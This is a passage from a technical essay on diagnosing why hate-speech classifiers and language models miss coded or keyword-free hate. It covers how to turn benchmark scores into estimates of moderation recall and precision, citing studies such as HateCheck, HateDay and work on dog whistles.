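The judges should see the post before the other tests are run, because those tests all depend on its label being right. They need the glossary entry and the same context the original annotators had. If most of them decide that the writer probably meant the word in its everyday sense, the classifier made no error and the diagnosis ends.

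If the judges confirm the label, the tester runs six variations. Each of the four remaining causes predicts a different pattern of answers:

| Input | Relies on slurs | Misses the inference | Doesn't know the term | Has a higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The post with [SLUR] instead of the coded term | Flags | Flags | Flags | Probably flags |
| The post with [GROUP] instead of the coded term | Clears | Clears | Flags | Clears |
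| The original post plus a glossary entry | Clears | Clears | Flags | Clears |
| The implied claim alone: "[GROUP] made this street dangerous" | Clears | Flags | Flags | Clears |
| The [GROUP] version plus a policy against blaming groups for crime | Clears | Clears | Flags | Flags |
| A harmless sentence: "A man on the bus called me a [SLUR] today" | Flags | Clears | Clears | Clears |

In practice, a model may neither know the term nor draw the inference, in which case the glossary entry won't be enough by itself. An encoder classifier can't follow a glossary or a policy, so only the edits to the post are useful for diagnosing its errors.

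The edits also need controls. If the glossary entry makes the model flag the post, the tester should add the same entry to a harmless sentence that uses the word in its everyday sense. If the model flags both, the entry may have made it more likely to flag the word in any sense. One changed answer could be due to chance, so it's better to run the tests on 50 or 100 missed items, with a few rewordings of each, and report how many fit each pattern.

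### Reliance on particular words

Shortcut learning happens when a model relies on a feature that predicts the right answer in its training data but isn't what makes the answer right. Training rewards correct labels, whatever features the classifier uses to produce them. If most training posts with a slur are hateful and most others aren't, a classifier can get most labels right by flagging slurs, which is easier to learn than working out who is attacking whom. The shortcut fails on hateful posts without slurs and on non-hateful posts that contain them.

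Dixon, Li and colleagues described an early case in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2018). A classifier trained on Wikipedia comments gave high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man", because "gay" was much more common in toxic comments than in the rest of the data. Adding harmless text that contained such words reduced the bias.

Swapping words in an otherwise identical sentence reveals a classifier's reliance on particular words. Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues (2023), in *From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns*, took 237 hateful templates from HateCheck and filled each with ordinary group names, slurs or coded terms. They ran the resulting 7,665 sentences through Google's Perspective. As expected, its average toxicity score was lowest for the coded terms. But slurs, especially antisemitic ones, scored lower on average than ordinary group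 names. Perspective may not have recognized that some of the slurs referred to a group at all.

The slur swap works only if the classifier recognizes the slur, so a tester should try several. The opposite edit, adding a slur to a harmless sentence, needs a sentence that clearly stays harmless, such as one in which someone reports abuse they received. "All [SLUR] are great people" is a poor choice because the correct label is unclear.

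Friendly words can mislead a classifier too. Wang and colleagues describe a post that their system missed, apparently because workplace words such as "promotion" led it to overlook a sexist insult. In another post, "enjoy" and "facilities" seem to have led the system to interpret the scene as harmless and miss an allusion to the persecution of a minority. An early stage of the system made the opposite error when it classified a comment as hate speech because it used aggressive words to praise a player's skill.

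These explanations are plausible, but they come only from reading the examples. Replacing "enjoy" with a neutral verb would test the second one. If the system still missed the post, the likelier cause would be the inference the post requires or the history behind that inference.

### Missed inferences

To test for a missed inference, the tester should make two separate requests. In the first, the tester gives the model the post with [GROUP] in place of the coded term and asks what the writer is saying. In the second, the tester gives it only the claim "[GROUP] made this street dangerous" and asks whether that is hateful.

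If the model can't work out what a post implies but recognizes the implied claim as hateful when it is stated outright, the model is failing at the inference. If it does both correctly and still labels the post not hateful, it can draw the inference but doesn't do so when classifying. Asking it to write down the implied claim before choosing a label may then be enough to fix the error.

The claim has to be separate from the post, because a model that receives both can flag the claim without connecting it to the post. This may have happened in Su and colleagues' added-premise experiment.

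A question such as "What does this imply about [GROUP]?" can also lead the model to an answer by suggesting that there is something to find. An open question is safer, and the tester should ask the same one about a contrast item such as "This was a safe street until the bypass opened." If the model finds hidden hostility there too, it is responding to the question rather than the item.

### What language models know about coded terms

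A dog whistle is an expression that sounds ordinary to most people but has a second meaning for a particular audience. Some dog whistles are hateful, but others only signal that the speaker belongs to a religious or political group.

Mendelsohn and colleagues compiled a glossary of 340 dog whistles and tested whether GPT-3, a model now several generations old, could explain them. They used 12 prompts for each of 480 forms of the terms, then checked all 5,760 answers by hand. The share that gave the hidden meaning depended heavily on the prompt:

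| | Asked what the term means | Asked what it "secretly" means |
|---|---|---|
| No definition of a dog whistle | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

GPT-3 gave at least one right answer for 80.3% of the dog whistles, so a wrong answer to a single prompt is weak evidence that a model can't interpret a term. GPT-3 was right much more often about terms from formal or offline speech (56.0% of answers) than about informal online terms (29.4%), which are more likely to appear in social media posts.

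In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) tested whether models could recognize dog whistles in context. For each of 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle, models had to decide whether one was present, identify it and define it. Crowdworkers did the same, but chose terms and definitions from a list. The models tested are also outdated.

| Accuracy | Presence | Identification | Definition |
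|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 66.8% | 49.0% | 47.3% |
| GPT-4, no examples in prompt | 85.0% | 59.8% | 54.6% |
| GPT-4, with examples | 86.6% | 71.1% | 67.0% |
| Gemini, with examples | 86.7% | 75.5% | 73.5% |

When given no examples, GPT-4 correctly judged whether a dog whistle was present far more often than it correctly defined the term. Kruk and colleagues found that models often noticed that a sentence contained a dog whistle but picked out some other provocative phrase as the whistle. A classifier can therefore label an item correctly without knowing the term, so it's worth running the glossary test on some of the items it got right.

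The researchers then supplied the coded meaning and asked which of about ten sentences used the term that way. When they kept only the answers GPT-4 gave consistently across repeated runs, about 96% of the sentences it picked were dog whistles. This approach missed some dog whistles. The researchers didn't run the same test without the coded meaning, so the study doesn't show how much supplying it helped.

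The method was less precise at a larger scale. Kruk and colleagues used it to build a dataset of 16,550 examples from Reddit and the US Congress, then checked 400 by hand and confirmed 85.3% of those. Some of the rest were dog whistles with a meaning different from the glossary's. For instance, the glossary lists "terrorist" as anti-Muslim, but some Reddit users applied it to liberals. Others came from people criticizing the coded usage. Glossary entries should therefore have a date, and a model shouldn't treat every match as hostile.

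*IYKYK* (De Kock, Riabi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.3, a model from 2024, could define in-group terms from two extremist forums, one misogynist and one white supremacist. Experts judged the answers. The model correctly defined 44.7% of the misogynist forum's terms when given only a general definition of in-group language, and 90.3% when given fuller instructions and ten posts that used the term.

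Ten posts helped less with the white supremacist forum, where the model reached 73.5%. De Kock and colleagues suggest that this forum uses more acronyms and symbols, which readers often can't work out from the surrounding words. Hateful terms that also have an everyday meaning caused errors too. For one transphobic term, all ten posts happened to use the word literally.

In a related task, the models had to decide whether a word was in-group language. Example posts generally raised recall but lowered precision, perhaps because the prompt said that the posts came from an extremist forum. That's a good reason to pair any glossary test with a harmless sentence that uses the same word.

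Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Surface Forms*, tested newer models on 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky. They looked for coded language on any topic, not only hate, and 44.8% of the posts contained some. With four labelled examples but no further guidance, the models did better at recognizing that a post was coded than at finding every coded expression:

| Model | Accuracy on whole posts | Share of coded expressions found |
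|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5% | 48.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 82.2% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 79.8% | 53.4% |

A detailed guide to the forms of coded language raised GPT-5.4's accuracy to 84.3% and the share of expressions it found to 62.3%, but the share of its picks that were correct fell from 79.1% to 70.7%. The other two models gained less.

These results suggest that newer models still miss a good deal of coded language without help from the prompt. They don't measure knowledge of hateful dog whistles, because a model can flag a word as coded without identifying its meaning, and the posts cover many subjects.

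### A different threshold for hate

A model may interpret a post correctly and still not label it hateful because it applies a narrow definition of hate speech. A quick check is to ask the model which definition it applied. If its response limits hate speech to slurs and calls for violence, the tester can supply a definition that also covers blaming a group for crime and see whether the label changes. A changed label is better evidence that the definition caused the error than the model's description of its own rule.

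Running each item under several definitions extends the test to a whole benchmark. Dragomir (2026) did this in a bachelor's thesis at Delft, *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?*, running two older small models on HateCheck under seven definitions while keeping the labels fixed. Qwen 2.5 classified 73.7% of the items correctly under every definition, 20.2% incorrectly under some, and 6.1% incorrectly under all seven.

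The definitions affected the two models differently. One based on Croatian criminal law made Llama 3 flag more of everything, missing only 2% of the hateful items but wrongly flagging 47% of the others. The same definition made Qwen miss 18% of the hateful items, far more than any other definition did. So a tester can't assume that a stricter-sounding policy will make a model flag less.

When a model gets an item wrong under every definition, the threshold alone probably doesn't explain the error. Llama 3 made 355 such errors, 195 of them on counter-speech, such as "You have to stop calling [GROUP] disgusting." Dragomir concludes that the models detect hateful expressions more than hateful meaning. That seems right for counter-speech, and it suggests that the models rely on particular words.

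But another 62 of the 355 were abuse of individuals or of groups such as professions. Llama 3 may have read these items correctly but labelled all abuse as hate, regardless of the definition. An error that persists under every definition can therefore still come from a different threshold for what counts as hate.

The thesis also shows why guesses about thresholds need testing. Dragomir suggests that a restrictive definition might make a model less likely to flag "I care more about the dirt under my shoe than about [GROUP]", which expresses contempt but doesn't call for harm. But for one group, the sentence was misclassified under several definitions and correctly classified under the restrictive one.

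### Wrong labels

Judges can make the same mistakes as the model. *ToxiFrench* (2025) describes a French post in which the name of one nationality is code for people of another origin. GPT-4o-mini took the name literally, and the paper points out that an annotator who didn't know the code would probably do the same. Judges of coded terms need either the glossary or experience of the community that uses them.

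Judges should also recheck items that the classifier got right, because rechecking only its errors can raise its score but never lower it. Suppose a classifier flags 120 of 200 hateful items, for a recall of 60%. If judges recheck the 80 misses and reject 20 of the labels, recall rises to 120/180, or 67%. If they also recheck the 120 flagged items and reject 12, recall is 108/168, or 64%. The judges shouldn't know which items the classifier missed, since that could influence their answers.

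### The same sentence about seven groups

Swapping one group name for another can show whether a classifier treats groups consistently. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) filled each of 421 HateCheck templates, 325 of them hateful, with the same seven group names. In September 2026, they ran the full benchmark on four models: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Each model had to return a label, a confidence score and a short reason.

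All four looked excellent overall, with balanced accuracy between 95.3% and 96.6%. To find differences between groups, Wang and Song calculated each group's excess error:

Δ(g) = (1 / |T|) × Σₜ [ e(t, g) − (1/6) × Σₕ e(t, h) ]

T is the set of templates, and e(t, g) is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g and 0 otherwise. The inner sum covers the other six groups. If the model misses a template only for women, that template adds 1 to the sum for women. If it misses the template for all seven groups, it adds 0, so a sentence that is hard regardless of the group doesn't count against any group.

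On hateful templates, excess error shows how much more often a model misses hate against one group than the same hate against the others:

| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women (95% interval) | Same, with a definition in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hy4 | 95.9% | 8.3 points (5.4 to 11.2) | 6.7 points |
| DeepSeek | 96.6% | 4.4 points (2.3 to 6.6) | 2.6 points |
| GLM | 96.5% | 1.6 points (0.4 to 3.1) | 1.5 points |
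| MiniMax | 95.3% | 0.6 points (−0.1 to 1.5) | Not given here |

Hy4 missed 30 of the 325 hateful templates when they targeted women and 15 when they targeted immigrants. The published rates imply only three or four misses across the other five groups combined. Röttger and colleagues found a similar weakness in BERT in 2021.

Adding HateCheck's definition, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, slightly narrowed the gap for women in Hy4 and DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. The definition had a clearer effect on the results for immigrants, whom it doesn't mention. Hy4's excess misses for them rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. It missed 13 statements that it had caught before, and its stated reason was that the definition didn't list immigrants, so the prompt caused these threshold errors.

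The apparent gaps in false positives between groups came mostly from differences in the items HateCheck includes for each group. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of the non-hateful items about Black people but no more than 3.6% for any other group. Eight of its 13 errors for Black people were on reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. On templates shared by all seven groups, the excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8.

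Other errors affected all groups alike. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 items that quote hate to challenge it. Its explanations often mentioned the quotation but still cited the language as a reason to flag the item. Adding a line to the prompt saying that the policy allows quoting hate speech to condemn it would show whether the model's threshold caused these errors.

All four models got the same 26 items wrong, when only 2.7 would be expected if their errors were independent within each type of item. Twenty-four of the 26 were abuse of individuals or unprotected targets, such as "You are human garbage." HateCheck labels these non-hateful, but the models evidently apply a broader definition of hate speech. When several unrelated models make the same error, the definition and the label are the first things to check.

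Wang and Song also examined whether scoring items in pairs adds information. In the comparisons they report, the share of pairs a model got completely right was within 0.8 points of what its accuracy on each half would predict. Checking whether errors occurred together was more useful. Hy4's errors on HateCheck statements and their respelled versions had a correlation of 0.55, which suggests a consistent weakness rather than random mistakes.

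Sending low-confidence answers to human reviewers wouldn't close the gap for women, because the models' confidence in their errors didn't differ systematically between groups. It would also work poorly for MiniMax, whose reported confidence was at least 90% in 84% of its errors.

The study is a limited guide to hate speech without keywords because HateCheck's sentences are short and mostly explicit, and all four models come from Chinese developers. The test also assumes that changing the group named in a sentence doesn't change the sentence's meaning, which is reasonable for "I hate [GROUP]" but less so for a stereotype that people apply to only one group.

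A label also doesn't show differences that don't cross the cut-off. In *When to Invoke*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2026) instead ask the model for a probability of hate and subtract the probability it gives to the same sentence with a blank placeholder. In their illustration, one sentence scores 0.88, 0.69 and 0.82 for three groups. Their method summarizes these differences as a variance, but the variance here is only about 0.006, so the three scores are easier to interpret.

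One proposed remedy is to tell the model that its scores for different groups should be nearly equal. This can make the output more consistent, but it can't show that the model interprets the sentence any better. To diagnose errors, a tester should use the scores from before this correction.

### A stated reason may not be the cause

Wang and Song compared models' reasons for missing a statement about women with their reasons for flagging the same statement about other groups. Hy4's reason for missing a sentence about "women like you" was that it expressed personal dislike of one individual, but its reason for flagging the version about "trans people like you" was that it attacked a group. Wang and Song counted a template as showing this contrast if the reason for the miss was that the statement was personal or didn't target a group, and at least one reason for a correct answer mentioned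 protected status. The contrast appeared in 22 of the 30 templates where Hy4 missed the version about women, 9 of 16 for DeepSeek, 4 of 6 for GLM and neither of the 2 for MiniMax.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that answers "not hateful" has to give some reason, and an obvious one is that the statement doesn't target a protected group. The requirement about correct answers added nothing, because the contrast counts match the share of misses whose reasons denied or personalized the attack. Wang and Song also identified these reasons by searching for set phrases, which can misclassify an explanation.

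A model's stated reason may not be what caused its answer. Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023) by arranging the examples in a prompt so that the correct option was always "(A)". The models' answers shifted towards "(A)", but their explanations didn't mention the pattern. Wang and Song accept this limit and treat the reasons as a record of the model's stated rule.

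Hy4 wrongly cleared a sentence that called women in general sickening, which can't be read as dislike of one individual. The usual "personal dislike" explanation may fit some of Hy4's misses, but it can't account for all of them.

A tester can check the explanation by editing the sentence. If Hy4 clears "I can't stand women like you" because it treats the sentence as an attack on one person, it should flag "I can't stand women." If it clears both, the explanation is wrong or incomplete. The tester could also add a rule that abusing one woman for being a woman counts as hate speech, then check whether the model flags the original sentence while still clearing ordinary insults to individual women.

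## Turning test results into an estimate of moderation accuracy

To estimate how much of a platform's hate speech a classifier would catch, and how many of its flags would be wrong, we need to know what people post there as well as the classifier's separate scores for explicit and keyword-free items.

### Overall recall is a weighted average

Suppose that a share p of a platform's hateful posts is explicit and the rest is keyword-free. If a classifier's recall is E on the explicit posts and K on the keyword-free ones, its overall recall is:

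R = pE + (1 − p)K

Two models that Su and colleagues tested on SoftHateBench show how much p matters. GPT-5-mini caught 91.6% of the original posts and 49.8% of the veiled ones. Gemma3-4B caught 97.4% and 42.0%. If the originals stand for explicit hate and the veiled posts for keyword-free hate, overall recall is:

| Explicit share of the hate (p) | GPT-5-mini | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 87.4% | 91.9% |
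| 57% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
| 50% | 70.7% | 69.7% |
| 10% | 54.0% | 47.5% |

Gemma leads by 5.8 points on explicit posts, and GPT-5-mini leads by 7.8 points on keyword-free ones. If p is the share of hateful posts that are explicit, the models tie when 5.8p = 7.8(1 − p), so p is about 0.57. Gemma catches more hate when p is higher than that, and GPT-5-mini catches more when it is lower. If one model were better on both kinds of post, it would lead at any value of p.

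The example illustrates the arithmetic but doesn't show which model is better, because about a third of the veiled posts may not be hateful and Gemma's false-positive rate is unknown.

### Where the explicit share comes from

The builder of a test set chooses what share of its hateful posts are explicit, so p, the share on the platform, has to be measured there. The reliable way is to label a random sample of the platform's posts, then sort the hateful ones using the test set's word list and reading rules.

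Posts that a classifier has already flagged give too high an estimate of p, the share of hateful posts that are explicit, because the classifier misses more of the keyword-free hate. If half of all hateful posts were explicit, explicit posts would make up 65% of the hate that GPT-5-mini caught and 70% of the hate that Gemma caught. Using those figures as p would make both models look better than they are.

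Published datasets are no substitute either, because their mix depends on how their builders searched for posts.

### Precision falls when hate is rare

Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all posts that are hateful. If a classifier has 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, and 1% of a platform's posts are hateful, then of 10,000 posts, 100 are hateful and the classifier flags 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 posts. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, so its precision is about 15%.

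In general, with prevalence π, recall R and false-positive rate F:

precision = πR / [πR + (1 − π)F]

The same classifier would have these precisions at other levels of prevalence:

| Share of posts that are hateful | Precision |
|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test set | 95% |
| 10% | 67% |
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.29% | 5% |

When hate speech is rare, the false-positive rate affects precision far more than recall does. At 1% prevalence, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has a precision of about 15%. Raising recall to 100% would increase precision only to 17%, while cutting the false-positive rate to 1% would increase it to 48%.

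When hate is rare, catching more keyword-free hate can mean wrongly flagging many more harmless posts. Suppose 1% of posts are hateful and half of those are keyword-free. A lower cut-off raises recall on the keyword-free half from 50% to 70%, but it also raises the false-positive rate from 5% to 6%. In 10,000 posts, the classifier would catch 10 more hateful posts and wrongly flag 99 more harmless ones.

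### Sampling error

A test set is a sample, so a different set of similar items would give a somewhat different score. For a recall of r measured on n items, the usual 95% margin of error is:

margin = 1.96 × √[r(1 − r) / n]

A recall of 50% on 200 items has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the true figure is probably between 43% and 57%. On 30 items, the margin is about 18 points. Halving the margin takes four times as many items.

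The formula is unreliable for scores near 0% or 100%. A classifier that catches none of 30 items would get a margin of error of zero, even though 30 items are too few to establish its exact catch rate. The Wilson interval, which Su and colleagues used for their label checks, gives a more sensible range of 0% to 11%.

When two classifiers label the same items, the difference in their accuracy comes only from the items they disagree on. Suppose they disagree on 30 of 200 hateful items, and the first is right on 20 of those and the second on 10. The first is 5 percentage points more accurate, but the margin of error on that difference is also about 5 points, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

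Overall recall has a margin too, which combines the uncertainty in E, K and p:

margin(R)² = [p × margin(E)]² + [(1 − p) × margin(K)]² + [(E − K) × margin(p)]²

For example, a classifier might catch 92% of 200 explicit test items and 50% of 200 keyword-free ones. Annotators might then label 10,000 random posts from the platform and find 100 hateful ones, 60 of them explicit. Estimated overall recall would be 0.6 × 92% + 0.4 × 50%, or about 75%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. More than half of the squared margin comes from uncertainty in p, the explicit share of hateful posts, so labelling more random posts would narrow the margin more than writing more test items.

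The team could skip the slices and measure recall directly on those 100 hateful posts, but the margin of error would be over 8 points. The weighted estimate is more precise because it uses 400 extra items, but it assumes that the test items are about as hard as the platform's own posts. The random sample offers a rough check on this assumption. If the classifier caught only 10 of the sample's 40 keyword-free posts but half of the test items, the test items would probably be too easy.

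These margins don't account for wrong labels. They are also too narrow for test sets such as HateCheck, where many cases come from the same template and a classifier tends to get them right or wrong together.

### HateDay, a random sample of one day on Twitter

Few researchers have tested classifiers on random posts, because so many have to be labelled to find any hate. Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *HATEDAY*, started from all 375 million tweets posted in the 24 hours from September 21, 2022. They drew a random sample of 20,000 tweets in each of eight languages (Arabic, English, French, German, Indonesian, Portuguese, Spanish and Turkish). They also drew a sample from each of four countries where people tweet mostly in English (the United States, India, Nigeria and Kenya).

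Three trained annotators labelled each tweet as hateful, offensive or neutral, and the majority label was final. On average, 0.7% of the tweets were hateful, ranging from 0.2% in Kenya to 1.7% in India.

Tonneau and colleagues scored classifiers by average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall as the cut-off falls. Across models, languages and countries, average precision was 87.2% on HateCheck, 40% on existing academic datasets and 9.4% on the random tweets.

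Those three figures exaggerate how much harder real tweets are. Average precision depends on how common hateful posts are, and a classifier that ranked posts at random would score about 69% on the English HateCheck but only about 0.7% on HateDay. The classifiers were therefore much better than chance on real tweets. But the low figure is the relevant one for a moderator, because it reflects how many flagged posts are hateful.

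Prevalence can't explain why the order of the systems changed, since they all labelled the same tweets. Here are four of the English results:

| System | Average precision on HateCheck | On random English tweets |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa trained on DynaHate | 98.7% | 4.2% ± 2.2 |
| Perspective | 95.1% | 10.1% ± 3.5 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 88.5% | 4.6% |
| BERTweet trained on hate speech | 82.2% | 9.0% ± 3.9 |

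RoBERTa was nearly perfect on HateCheck but did much worse than Perspective on real tweets. Only about 80 of the 20,000 English tweets were hateful, so the margins of error are wide, but those of RoBERTa and Perspective don't overlap. Someone who chose a classifier by its HateCheck score would have chosen the wrong one for this stream of tweets.

Results also varied by language and country. The best systems averaged 23.1% on the five European languages and 9.3% on the other three. Tonneau and colleagues found that scores were higher where academic datasets focus on the groups that people actually attack (a correlation of 0.76 across the 12 samples), but found no significant link between scores and the amount of labelled data. Prevalence may explain part of the pattern. India had the highest score, 42.9%, but also the highest prevalence of hate, which by itself raises average precision.

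### Why offensive posts lower precision

Many of the false positives were offensive tweets, such as insults and swearing that don't target a protected group. Offensive tweets made up 32.3% of the 50 tweets that the best classifier scored highest in each sample. They share much of their vocabulary with hate speech and are from 2.5 times as common in French to 19 times as common in Portuguese.

Suppose that the 9,900 non-hateful posts in the random sample for the hypothetical classifier above include 600 offensive ones. The classifier wrongly flags 150 of these (25%) and 147 of the 9,300 neutral posts (1.6%). These offensive posts make up 6% of the stream but half of the false positives. With about 75 hateful posts caught, precision is 20%. If the classifier flagged none of the offensive posts, precision would be 34%.

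Other false positives in HateDay quoted hate speech, or were replies that might have been hateful but made no sense without the rest of the conversation. Compared with hateful tweets in general, the ones classifiers missed were more often about politics, and annotators had disagreed about them more often. That fits with classifiers missing hate that readers have to infer, but HateDay doesn't label hate as explicit or implicit, so its data can't confirm this.

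*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, a larger study by much of the same team, labelled 540,000 tweets from the same day under Twitter's own policy. It found that 0.29% were hateful, less than half of HateDay's figure. This is probably partly because HateDay counts hatred of political groups, which accounts for up to 66% of the hate in a sample. The choice of definition can therefore halve prevalence, which roughly halves precision.

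The newer study also tested GPT-5.1, a more capable model than any in HateDay. The model reached high recall only with very low precision. The best older classifiers did not achieve both high precision and high recall at any cut-off.

Those classifiers were better at ranking posts than at labelling them. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% by score. HateDay's authors give a formula that converts this into work for human reviewers:

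share of posts to review = recall × prevalence / precision

At 50% recall and 0.29% prevalence, reviewing 3.2% of tweets implies a precision of about 4.5%, or one hateful tweet in every 22 reviewed. This precision is a poor basis for automatic removal but may be acceptable for a review queue.

### Keyword-free tests aren't representative either

HateDay is a good reason to distrust scores from slur-heavy benchmarks, but the same objection applies to keyword-free tests, because their builders choose how many items are hateful, which groups those items attack and how veiled the hostility is. A recall of 50% on veiled posts estimates K at best. It estimates how much hate a classifier would miss on a platform only if nearly all the hate there is veiled in the same way.

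Builders choose non-hateful contrast items because they are hard to classify, so the false-positive rate on them is usually much higher than on ordinary posts. Perspective wrongly flagged about half of HateCheck's non-hateful cases, a rate that would make a moderation service useless if it applied to all harmless tweets. Contrast items are good for finding weaknesses, but the false-positive rate in the precision formula should come from random posts.

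A random sample contains too little hate to measure recall on keyword-free posts well. Labelling HateDay's roughly 80 hateful English tweets as explicit or keyword-free would estimate p with a margin of error of up to 11 percentage points, and might leave only a few dozen keyword-free posts to test on. The two kinds of data work best together, with the random sample used to estimate prevalence, p and the false-positive rate, and the purpose-built slices used to estimate E and K.

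### Do benchmark rankings last as language changes?

HateDay covers one day in 2022, and most benchmarks are older. *Hatevolution* (Di Bonaventura, McGillivray and colleagues, 2025) examined whether scores on fixed benchmarks predict how well models do as language changes. The team ran 20 models, including GPT-4o and Perspective, on HateCheck, HateXplain, Latent Hatred and Dynabench, which holds the DynaHate texts. They then ran the same models on two tests of language change. One used 3,000 Reddit posts from 2017 to 2022 and scored each year separately. The other used 341 sentence pairs in which the second sentence replaces one word of the first with a recent coinage such as "doomscrolling".

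They used rank correlation to compare the models' order on each benchmark with the models' order on each new test. A correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The eight correlations they report range from −0.31 to 0.19, and they conclude that fixed benchmarks are unreliable predictors. With only 20 models, the 90% intervals for all eight correlations include zero, so these figures don't establish a negative relation.

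However, the published correlations don't match the scores in the paper's tables. Ranking the 20 models by their published macro-F1 gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.75 between the benchmarks and the Reddit test, and 0.57 to 0.68 between the benchmarks and the new-word test. One small model, FLAN-T5-small, is last or second to last on all four benchmarks and second to last on the Reddit posts. The published correlations probably result from a calculation error.

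Even with the corrected figures, a benchmark is not a good way to choose between strong models, because much of the correlation comes from models that do badly on everything. Among the ten best models on HateCheck, the correlation with the Reddit test is −0.22, which is no evidence of a relation with only ten models. The top three on HateCheck were all versions of RoBERTa trained on DynaHate, and they came ninth to eleventh on the Reddit test. One of them appears to be the same RoBERTa that did poorly on HateDay.

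Di Bonaventura and colleagues also found that most models were worse at detecting hateful posts from 2022 than those from 2017. GPT-4o's F1 for the hateful class fell from 0.76 to 0.60. The researchers suggest that the models rely on older associations between words and hate, but GPT-4o's F1 fell mainly because a smaller share of the 2022 posts were hateful, which lowers precision. FLAN-T5-small evidently labelled every Reddit post non-hateful, and its scores imply that the hateful share of the sample fell from about 50% in 2017 to 29% in 2022. Given those shares, GPT-4o caught about 81% of the hateful posts in both years, and its false-positive rate rose only from about 31% to 36%.

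In the new-word test, six of the 20 models changed their label for more than 10% of the pairs. The researchers didn't swap in familiar synonyms as a control, so it isn't clear how many of those changes any rewording would have caused. Most new words of this kind also aren't hateful, so the test provides little evidence about how models handle new coded terms.

### How new coded terms spread

Tracking the terms themselves gives better evidence that keyword-free tests go out of date. In *Lexical laundering*, Benzoni (2026) followed several expressions from the forum 4chan to larger platforms. He used about 305,000 antisemitic posts that ISD, an extremism research organisation, collected from more than 15 platforms and forums between September 2025 and March 2026.

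Openly abusive terms mostly stayed on the platforms where they began. For one family of compound slurs, nearly three quarters of uses were on 4chan. Terms that outsiders don't recognise spread further. An invented number that mocks the death toll of the Holocaust was used steadily on forums for years, then surged on X from October 2023, when the war in Gaza began. A term for processed food, based on a conspiracy theory about Jewish elites, appeared almost only on forums until the end of 2023. It spread across several platforms in late 2025, partly through health and wellness accounts.

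Benzoni chose these cases to illustrate a process, so they don't show how often it happens. Access to data also differed between platforms. But if deniable terms generally spread more easily than slurs, the explicit share of hate will tend to fall over time on large platforms, and estimates that use an old value of p will overstate classifiers' accuracy.

The correct label can change too. Many people who now use the food term apparently don't know its origin and just mean junk food. A post using it might have been clearly antisemitic on a forum in 2023 but ambiguous on X in 2026, so each test item needs a record of when and where it appeared.

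Word lists also go out of date, which affects whether an item counts as explicit or keyword-free. *HALTT* (2026), a lexicon that records neutral and derogatory senses, reports 338 occurrences of "shill" in its older texts and 1,115 in its modern ones. These raw counts don't separate senses, so they show only that the word became more common, not that it became more hostile.

A builder can search for new terms automatically. The method in *coded term discovery for online hate speech detection* picks out the expressions most typical of each post, drops those already known, and keeps the ones closest in meaning to known antisemitic language. It then removes expressions that openly refer to Jewish topics, which leaves the coded ones. Benzoni argues that systems based on similarity of meaning will miss the most successful terms, because these appear among ordinary talk about food or entertainment.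 He doesn't report testing this, but his argument is a good reason to have people who know the forums check for gaps.

Algorithmic feeds may also spread coded posts more than chains of followers do. *Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) reports signs of this for three widely shared posts with implicit or coded hate. Their longest chains of reshares had four to six steps, compared with 40 for a harmless viral post. Three posts are too few to generalise from, but a platform that wants to reduce exposure should weight hateful posts by views, which could give a different p from counting each post once.

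### A reporting template

Published evaluations often omit the information needed for these calculations. *Can AI reliably detect online hate?* (Vergani, 2026) summarises Iftikhar and Ayyasamy's review of 56 studies, of which only 30.4% fully addressed implicit hate and 35.7% fully reported an analysis of fairness or bias.

Results on non-hateful items need to be broken down by the group mentioned as well as by type of item. When *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026) repeated an earlier comparison of detectors, Perspective correctly flagged 87 texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508. One of the wrongly flagged texts was a positive statement about gay people. An average over all groups would have hidden much of this.

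The report should also include dates and versions. The same study found that updated versions of Detoxify detected hate better than earlier ones. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) treat Perspective's closure as a lesson for research that depends on such services.

The template below uses the hypothetical classifier from this section, with 200 contrast items added. Because it gives E and K separately, another platform can replace p and the prevalence with its own figures.

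| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Recall on each slice | Explicit: 92% ± 4 (200 items). Keyword-free: 50% ± 7 (200 items) |
| Weights and their source | 60% ± 10 of hate is explicit, from 100 hateful posts in a random sample of 10,000 |
| Estimated overall recall | 75% ± 5 |
| Prevalence | 1.0% ± 0.2, from the same random sample |
| False positives on random posts | 3.0% ± 0.3 overall; 25% of offensive posts and 1.6% of neutral ones |
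| False positives on contrast items | 30% ± 6 (200 items), with separate figures for each type and group |
| Estimated precision | About 20% |
| Labels | The definition, the share of items that judges confirmed, and scores on disputed items |
| Dates and versions | When people wrote the posts, when the test ran, and the versions of the model, prompt and word list |
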